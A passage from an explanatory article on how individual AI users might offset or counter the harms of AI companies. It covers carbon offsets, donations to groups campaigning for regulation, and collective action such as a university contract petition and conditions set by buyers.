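Offsetting means paying for a reduction in emissions as large as one's own. It suits carbon dioxide because a tonne does about the same damage wherever someone emits it. At $200 of damage a tonne, a light chat user would owe 14 cents a year and someone who uses agents as heavily as Hausfather about $74. An offset may cost less, but some schemes pay for cuts that would have happened anyway. A cautious user might therefore prefer to give the full amount to groups that campaign for clean power, as Couch does.

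A donation can also counter some of a company's political influence. AI companies and wealthy individuals gave $180 million to political groups before the November elections. Even if OpenAI had paid all of it from its $50 billion of revenue, a $240 subscription would have contributed 86 cents. Someone who keeps the subscription and gives $20 to a group that campaigns for AI regulation has probably done more for regulation than someone who cancels and does nothing else. But no small donation can offset the power that comes from the company's size.

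Other harms are harder to offset because the people who receive the money may not be the people who suffered. Paying for trees in Brazil doesn't help a child in Southaven who breathes exhaust from the turbines. Money for Kenya's Data Labelers Association at least reaches people who do the same kind of work as those who were harmed. No donation changes the fact that a developer took an author's book without consent.

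### Acting with others

PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* reports that business customers brought in about 40% of OpenAI's revenue early in 2026, and that the company expected them to reach half by the end of the year. A boycott of personal subscriptions doesn't affect that revenue, but employees and students can try to influence it. At the University of Edinburgh, a campaigner inspired by QuitGPT has collected 500 signatures asking the university to cancel a contract worth over a million dollars a year, as much as about 4,200 personal subscriptions. If the petition succeeds, each signature will have reduced OpenAI's revenue by as much as eight cancellations, so signing has a larger expected effect than cancelling even if the chance of success is only one in seven.

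Ethical Consumer likewise suggests that schools, workplaces and public bodies use its ratings when they buy AI. Besides changing supplier, these buyers can set conditions, such as published wages for data workers. The conditions have to cover the supplier's contractors too, because technology companies have sometimes moved work to another contractor as soon as workers won higher pay.

Political action can reduce harms that individual customers cannot. For example, a rule requiring catalysts on temporary gas turbines would protect the people of Southaven and Memphis regardless of how many people kept using Grok.
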